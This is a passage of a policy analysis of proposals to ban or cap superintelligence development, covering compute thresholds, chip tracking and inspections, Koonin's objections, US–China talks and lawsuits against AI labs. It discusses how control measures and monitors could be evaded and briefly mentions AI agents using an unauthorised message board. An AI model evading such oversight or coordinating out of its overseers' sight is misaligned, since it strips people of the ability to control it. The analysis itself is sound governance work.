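A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore permits more capable models each year. Training Heron takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, 20 times the Sanders–Casar figure. With threefold annual progress, a developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold in about two years and nine months. With sixfold annual progress, this would take 20 months. MIRI's lower limit would prevent it for nearly five years at the slower rate and three at the faster.

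These dates are based on efficiency improving steadily and equally at every scale, which may not happen. Some methods save a lot of compute on huge runs but little on small ones, so a low threshold could lose its effect more slowly than calculated. Lawmakers could not safely rely on this, because a single discovery might bring several years of progress at once.

### Computation that the total leaves out

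A threshold on pre-training also misses the training that developers now do afterwards. Suppose the model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train goes through another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the Sanders–Casar line, but the model stays under it if the law counts only pre-training. Drafters must also decide, as with Heron Mini, whether to count the computation that produced the training data.

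Developers can also start from an existing model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to pre-train it and may need relatively little computation to give it a new ability. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training to address this. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that allows further training on about 170 billion tokens. Adding a dangerous ability might take less, especially if the original model nearly had it.

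The computation a model uses to answer questions is harder to regulate than the computation used to train it. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens, tries the problem 100 times and picks the best attempt, it uses a thousand times as much. The answer may be far better, but the training total stays the same.

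Lawmakers can't solve this by adding all use to the total. At 1,000 tokens an answer, a service that gave 1.2 billion answers a week would reach 10²⁵ operations in 42 weeks, so a ban written that way would outlaw even a homework helper if enough people used it.

Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and forbidding anyone to run a system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. The second cap limits how much computing a system can do at once, however many customers it has had. It would still allow large groups of agents. If 1,200 agents, as many as used OpenAI's unauthorised message board in July, each ran on a 100-billion-parameter model and wrote 100 tokens a second, together they would use about one four-thousandth of the permitted speed. The law would also have to define a system, since 1,200 agents that share a plan might count as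 one or as 1,200.

### Keeping the number up to date

If a threshold becomes less effective over time, someone has to be able to change it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. Elected politicians would therefore keep control over who falls under the law. But if approval took two years, the ability achievable with a given amount of computation would grow by a factor of nine at the slower rate of progress and 36 at the faster. MIRI's draft would leave changes to the treaty's own technical body, which could act sooner but would answer to fewer voters.

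A legislature could write the adjustment into the statute, for example by dividing the threshold by three each year unless the agency published evidence of slower progress. Companies could plan for such a schedule, but after three years a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have fallen to 3.7 × 10²³, which a university with 100 good chips could reach. The ban would then cover many more organisations, most of them harmless, and inspectors would have to monitor them all.

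Adding an ability test can limit the harm from an outdated computation threshold. Developers whose training runs exceeded the threshold would have to submit their models for testing, and only models with the abilities named in the law would be forbidden. This works well for a licence. For a ban, it raises a milder form of the lawyer's objection, because a developer would have to train the model before anyone knew whether it was legal. Drafters who want certainty before training starts have to rely on a threshold that will sometimes forbid harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

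### Banning the research that erodes the limit

MIRI's draft treaty addresses the cause of the erosion by restricting research that would make frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, and research on methods for spreading training across ordinary consumer hardware. The treaty's agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

The arithmetic strongly favours a ban on research. Suppose it cut yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold. After three years, a fixed threshold would allow models that had once needed 3.4 times as much computation, compared with 27 times without the ban. A model as capable as Heron would stay above the Sanders–Casar threshold for more than seven years. Any threshold will soon become ineffective unless research slows or regulators lower the threshold regularly.

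Research that improves AI is much harder to define in a ban than a FLOP limit. Researchers who study a network's internals to make it safer may find parts that do nothing, and removing those parts makes the model cheaper to run. A better method for multiplying large tables of numbers would help both weather forecasters and AI developers. If the ban covered only research intended to improve AI, companies could relabel their work. If it covered any research with that effect, it would also apply to mathematicians who had never thought about AI.

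In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case within months, after others had published similar material. Courts might accept limits on large experiments more readily than limits on papers, because experiments use equipment that the state can already regulate. Such limits would not stop the spread of ideas tested on a small scale.

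The Sanders–Casar bill is narrower, at least as its sponsors describe it. They object to AI developing new AI in place of people, so human researchers could presumably keep looking for more efficient algorithms, at least for models below the 10²⁵ threshold. That respects scientific freedom, but their discoveries could allow developers to train increasingly capable models without crossing the threshold.

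### Who may lift the ban, and on what evidence

The October 2025 statement sets two conditions for ending its prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The March draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes both. Requiring both makes sense because scientists can judge whether people could control a superintelligence, but have no special authority over whether people should want one.

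The other proposals set very different conditions.

| Text | What it stops | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development or deployment of superintelligence | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A fully staffed Department of AI with clear rules |
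| March 2026 data-centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A law that expressly ends the moratorium |
| Aguirre's cap | Training or running systems above his limits | International agreement to raise them |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above its limits, and restricted research | A judgement that development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

A "permanent" ban in a statute lasts until a later Congress repeals it. The word means that no official can grant an exception in the meantime. The data-centre bill goes slightly further by requiring that any law ending it "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A court could not decide that a vaguer AI law had ended the moratorium by implication, though Congress could still end it with one sentence in a budget bill.

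The end of the Sanders–Casar pause depends on administrative progress rather than evidence about control. A government could fill the posts, write weak rules and end the pause even if nobody had learned anything new about controlling AI. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, the pause might never end. Once it did end, companies would need a charter, approval of their plans before development and final approval before release. The pause is therefore the first stage of a licensing system, whose protection of the public depends on the standard the department adopts.

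The statement's test is closer to what matters, but a statute could not use it as it stands. Suppose a law required 80% of a panel of 50 scientists to agree that superintelligence would be safe. Eleven sceptics could keep the ban in place, so the choice of members might decide the result before anyone looked at the evidence. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but also have the most to gain, so excluding them would make the panel more independent but less well informed.

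The law could make the panel's job easier by listing the evidence required. This might include a mathematical proof covering the most dangerous actions, two years in which independent teams failed to break a developer's containment, or monitors that reliably found forbidden behaviour that inspectors had secretly planted. None of these would prove that a superintelligence was safe, particularly if it could do things that no earlier model could, but they would give the panel's members firmer evidence to debate than their own forecasts.

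The panel should also be able to approve one kind of design at a time. An exception for provable designs would give developers a reason to build an architecture that makes proof practical. They would have no such reason if the panel had to lift the ban for all AI or none.

Some supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill already see the ban as something to revisit. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called it a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. An international ban would be harder to revisit, because every government might have to agree before any could proceed. This requirement would protect everyone from a country too easily satisfied with the evidence. It would also let one country keep the ban in force for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear that its rivals would benefit more.

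## Enforcing limits at home and across borders

A limit on AI development works only if somebody can detect a violation and has the power to respond. Inspectors can look for the specialised chips, electricity, large buildings and skilled staff that a developer needs to build a model, but no instrument can show them that the model is becoming dangerous.

### What an enforcer can observe

Chips are easiest to count before anyone sells them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty and explains how inspectors could enforce it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from a few factories, although China is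 building its own supply chain.

Chips that companies already own are harder to find, especially in small groups. The table uses the Nvidia H100, which draws about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The last column shows how long each site would take to train Heron, the imaginary model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips ran at half their rated speed. The judgements about detection come from Scher and colleagues.

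| H100 chips at one site | Approximate power | Could an enforcer find it? | Time to train Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Yes, it is hard to hide | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 6 years |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | With difficulty | 400 years |

The largest AI data centres now use hundreds of megawatts. They need new power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and their owners often announce the projects.

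A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company, which then knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is computing. A law could require cloud companies to check the identity of large customers and report unusually large orders.

Staff can report violations that monitoring equipment does not detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A secret project would need to recruit some of them and keep them all quiet. The draft treaty would cancel any contract that forbids staff to report violations, set up anonymous channels, and offer asylum to informants and their families. These protections would be weakest in a country that does not let its scientists travel.

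### Inspections under MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would give each country 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Each country would list its chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

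Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, because the treaty allows existing models to keep answering questions but restricts the training of new ones. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat some of the operator's declared work and compare the results. They could also limit the connections between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but not train new ones. The operator would have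 to switch off any chips whose use inspectors still could not determine.

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own satellites and intelligence services, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion.

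### Does 10²² FLOP take 16 chips a week?

MIRI's treaty would require developers to report any training run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group that could stay outside monitored facilities, would take 7.3 days to reach that figure. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can perform at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a utilisation of 50%, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed:

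10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions lead to a short run time. At 30% utilisation the run would take 12 days. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is more accurate and half as fast, it would take about 15 days even at 50% utilisation.

The same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban on training begins, and a secret run of that length would be impractical. But they could reach the treaty's limit on retraining existing models, which is ten times lower, in 73 days. A small hidden site is therefore a bigger problem for the rule on retraining than for the rule on new models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 16 chips might have to fall to eight, which would double these times but require inspectors to find even smaller sites.

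### Controls inside the chip

Aguirre wants to automate some of the inspectors' work using the chips themselves. His proposal, in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, starts from a security feature in which each chip holds a secret key, a number it uses to sign messages in a way nobody else can forge.

With metered computation, a regulator or manufacturer would send a chip signed permission for a fixed amount of work. The chip would count down as it worked and stop at zero until it received another permission, so officials could end a training run by not renewing the permission. With attested training, the chips would sign a record of the code, data and amount of computation used to produce a model, which an inspector could compare with the developer's declaration.

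Chips could also prove roughly where they are. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives within one millisecond of the request being sent, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. A slow reply proves less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

| Measure | State of development |
|---|---|
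| Secret keys and remote locking | In wide use on phones and some laptops |
| Location checks | The method is known, but US law did not require it for AI chips at the start of December 2026 |
| Metered computation | A design for AI chips; some server processors already have features that the maker can unlock remotely |
| Attested training | A design |
| Hardware lists of which chips may connect | A design |
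| Cameras, seals and resident inspectors | In use at nuclear sites |

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could resist secret tampering by a capable state, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Both can be right, since a lock that deters a phone thief may not stop a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Until controls can resist that kind of tampering, a treaty would have to rely on people inside data centres.

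Foreign buyers would also worry about who could switch off their chips. Aguirre suggests that each permission could require signatures from several authorities. This would stop any one government from acting alone, but it could also let a few block everyone else's work.

### Koonin's case that restraint will fail

The strongest case against all of this comes from Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders. But he argues, for three reasons, that governments cannot restrain the worldwide development of more capable systems.

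Koonin's first argument is that inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, and a test shakes the ground. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but developing them may require ordering suspicious DNA, running animal trials or vaccinating a population. A data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather. Developers can copy a model's weights in seconds, and the basic methods are public. In Koonin's words, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". AI could also weaken controls on biological weapons by designing dangerous sequences that the companies screening DNA orders do not recognise.

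Koonin's second reason is that states keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. He points to climate treaties, whose members have repeatedly missed or weakened their targets. Restraint on AI would require a greater sacrifice, because a country could lose military power as well as income. Democracies would comply in public view, while authoritarian states could promise to comply and continue their AI work in secret, so a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it.

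Finally, he thinks the benefits of AI are too broad for any government to give up for long. Nuclear weapons have one main use, whereas AI can help diagnose cancer, develop drugs, forecast the weather and increase crop yields. Doctors, farmers and programmers would all press for an end to the restrictions.

He also doubts that bank-style supervision would constrain AI companies. A bank cannot operate without a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI laboratory could escape supervision by moving abroad, spreading its work across several countries or publishing its models.

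Koonin would instead have American developers keep detailed safety records for a government body to inspect. He wants investment in defences against AI-enabled attacks, and the United States to stay at the frontier. International agreements would cover narrow, dangerous applications with few good uses, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems controlling nuclear forces. He also wants public money for interpretability research, because he thinks AI will probably not always be opaque. If he is right, oversight that is impossible today might become practical.

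### How well the argument holds

Koonin's argument about inspection is wrong for the largest training runs. A site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and it costs too much to pay for with a credit card. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, but they can't show how far a plant is enriching uranium either, which is why nuclear inspectors go inside. The main obstacle to inspecting AI sites the same way is getting permission to enter.

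His argument is much stronger for smaller training runs. If the computation needed for the same result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in four years 1,000 chips could train a model as capable as Heron in about a month. Scher and colleagues do not know whether intelligence services could find a site that small.

Limits are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because the best of them are only months behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, and they would try only to prevent extensive retraining. Enforcement could therefore delay the most capable systems but not remove abilities that have already spread.

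Whether states would defect depends on what their leaders believe. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would gain nothing by building it first, so restraint would serve its own interests. Cutting carbon emissions is different, because a country pays for the cuts itself and shares the benefit with everyone. Aguirre notes that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Koonin's prediction is a good guide until leaders in both countries change their minds.

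His argument about benefits applies less well to a ban that leaves present uses alone. MIRI's treaty would keep existing models running, so the loss would be future improvements. These may be large, but fewer people defend them than defend a tool that doctors already use. Koonin also wrote in June that public opposition in the United States was overwhelmingly to the uses of AI, not its development. But by late November, eight states and a group of non-profits had asked courts to restrict development itself.

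### Would a halt need global surveillance?

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised a related objection three years before Koonin. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. They reasoned that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of developers was growing.

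Yet they also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computation. They thought tracking computation and energy use could make this workable. If inspectors can find a large project to audit, they can also find it when it needs to be stopped. The claim about surveillance is therefore weak for today's frontier projects, but much stronger for the smaller projects that may matter later.

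Aguirre says that his limits would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, and that inspectors could measure computation without seeing data or models. He accepts that this would become harder as chips improved. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous if research continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

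They would prevent this by restricting the research, which means watching researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so this would be far narrower than monitoring every computer but still a serious intrusion.

### What earlier restraints achieved

| Restraint | Verification | Outcome |
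|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired weapons; North Korea joined, left and tested one |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union joined and ran a huge secret weapons programme |
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | None; scientists trusted one another | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |

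The nuclear treaty slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Koonin credits physical evidence and sustained American pressure on particular states, but adds that Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded inspectors for a time. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence would have to do better, because a single violation could be catastrophic.

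The biological treaty supports Koonin's argument more strongly. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official sponsors, employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

The pause in DNA research is a more encouraging case, though a much easier one. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked laboratories to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards that matched the risk, but still forbade the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence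 of safety grew. The pause lasted only seven months and affected few laboratories, most of which depended on public grants, whereas AI companies have to satisfy investors and compete with rivals.

Negotiators have sometimes limited a ban to what they could detect. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect. Similarly, an AI treaty could start with data centres of at least 100,000 chips and cover smaller ones as detection improved. This would exempt small projects at first, but countries would be more likely to trust a rule they could check.

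### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's public statements are consistent with a treaty but do not commit the country to one. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

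VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included the leaders' agreement on human control. The agreement would also be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply accepted it. It concerns military use, so it does not limit how capable a model may become.

The United States and China had already agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. The talks could start modestly, for example by exchanging lists of the largest data centres. But Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which rules out MIRI's treaty while he holds that view.

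### Chips for China

Congress is trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress veto licences to sell advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The Chip Security Act would require such chips to have a way to report their location. The Match Act would press American allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines.

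Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bills to the annual defence bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign it because Trump wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

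Some chips get past the existing controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. American authorities have spent more than a year investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, smuggled chips into China. A seller who knows only the buyer's address cannot tell where a chip goes next, but location tracking would help.

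Tracking a chip does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country without moving them, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Lawmakers added three bills to the defence bill but not a fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict such rentals. Amodei supports the three added bills and also wants to block China's remote access to data centres, according to The National.

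Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected market in which to improve its own chips. If he is right, export controls could make a later treaty harder to verify, since more of the world's AI chips would come from factories that inspectors could enter only with Beijing's consent. In the meantime, the controls may preserve the American lead that Amodei relies on to make a waiting period feasible. The tracking requirement would be useful for both export controls and a treaty, because enforcing either requires knowing where the chips are.

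### Penalties that deter

A penalty deters a company only if it outweighs what the company could gain by cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a developer, which would keep that gain even if it were caught. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. With an 80% chance, it would have to exceed only $12.5 billion. Better inspection therefore reduces the need for extreme fines, which a court might refuse to impose or a company might be unable to pay.

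Aguirre would hold developers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm even if they were careful, and would make some executives criminally responsible. He expects ordinary lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to these companies. The threat of prison may influence an executive more than a fine that shareholders pay. The Sanders–Casar bill is based on the same assumption.

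Punishing a country is harder. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions. If those measures failed, other members could try to disrupt the violator's project. But the two founding members could veto the council's decisions, and both have nuclear weapons, so these threats would be least credible against the countries with the most AI chips.

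### Asking a court to stop development

Some opponents of AI development are suing under existing law rather than waiting for Congress to pass a new AI statute. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that on 12 November four non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

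Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That admission could help the plaintiffs, because courts are more willing to halt an activity when money could not repair the damage. The companies can reply that warning of a possible catastrophe does not prove that one is likely. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defense.

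*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the non-profits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model. A judge would have to decide how to measure "more capable" and appoint someone to check compliance. Because the order would hold each company at its current level, the others could not catch up with the leader. It might also stop a company from replacing a dangerous model with a safer but more capable one.

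Plaintiffs in other cases want less. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No known test could show that a model meets that condition, so the order could amount to a ban.

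In response to Florida, OpenAI said AI policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to making rules through lawsuits. Even if the non-profits won everything they asked for, the order would bind only the five companies they sued, and a developer in China could continue.
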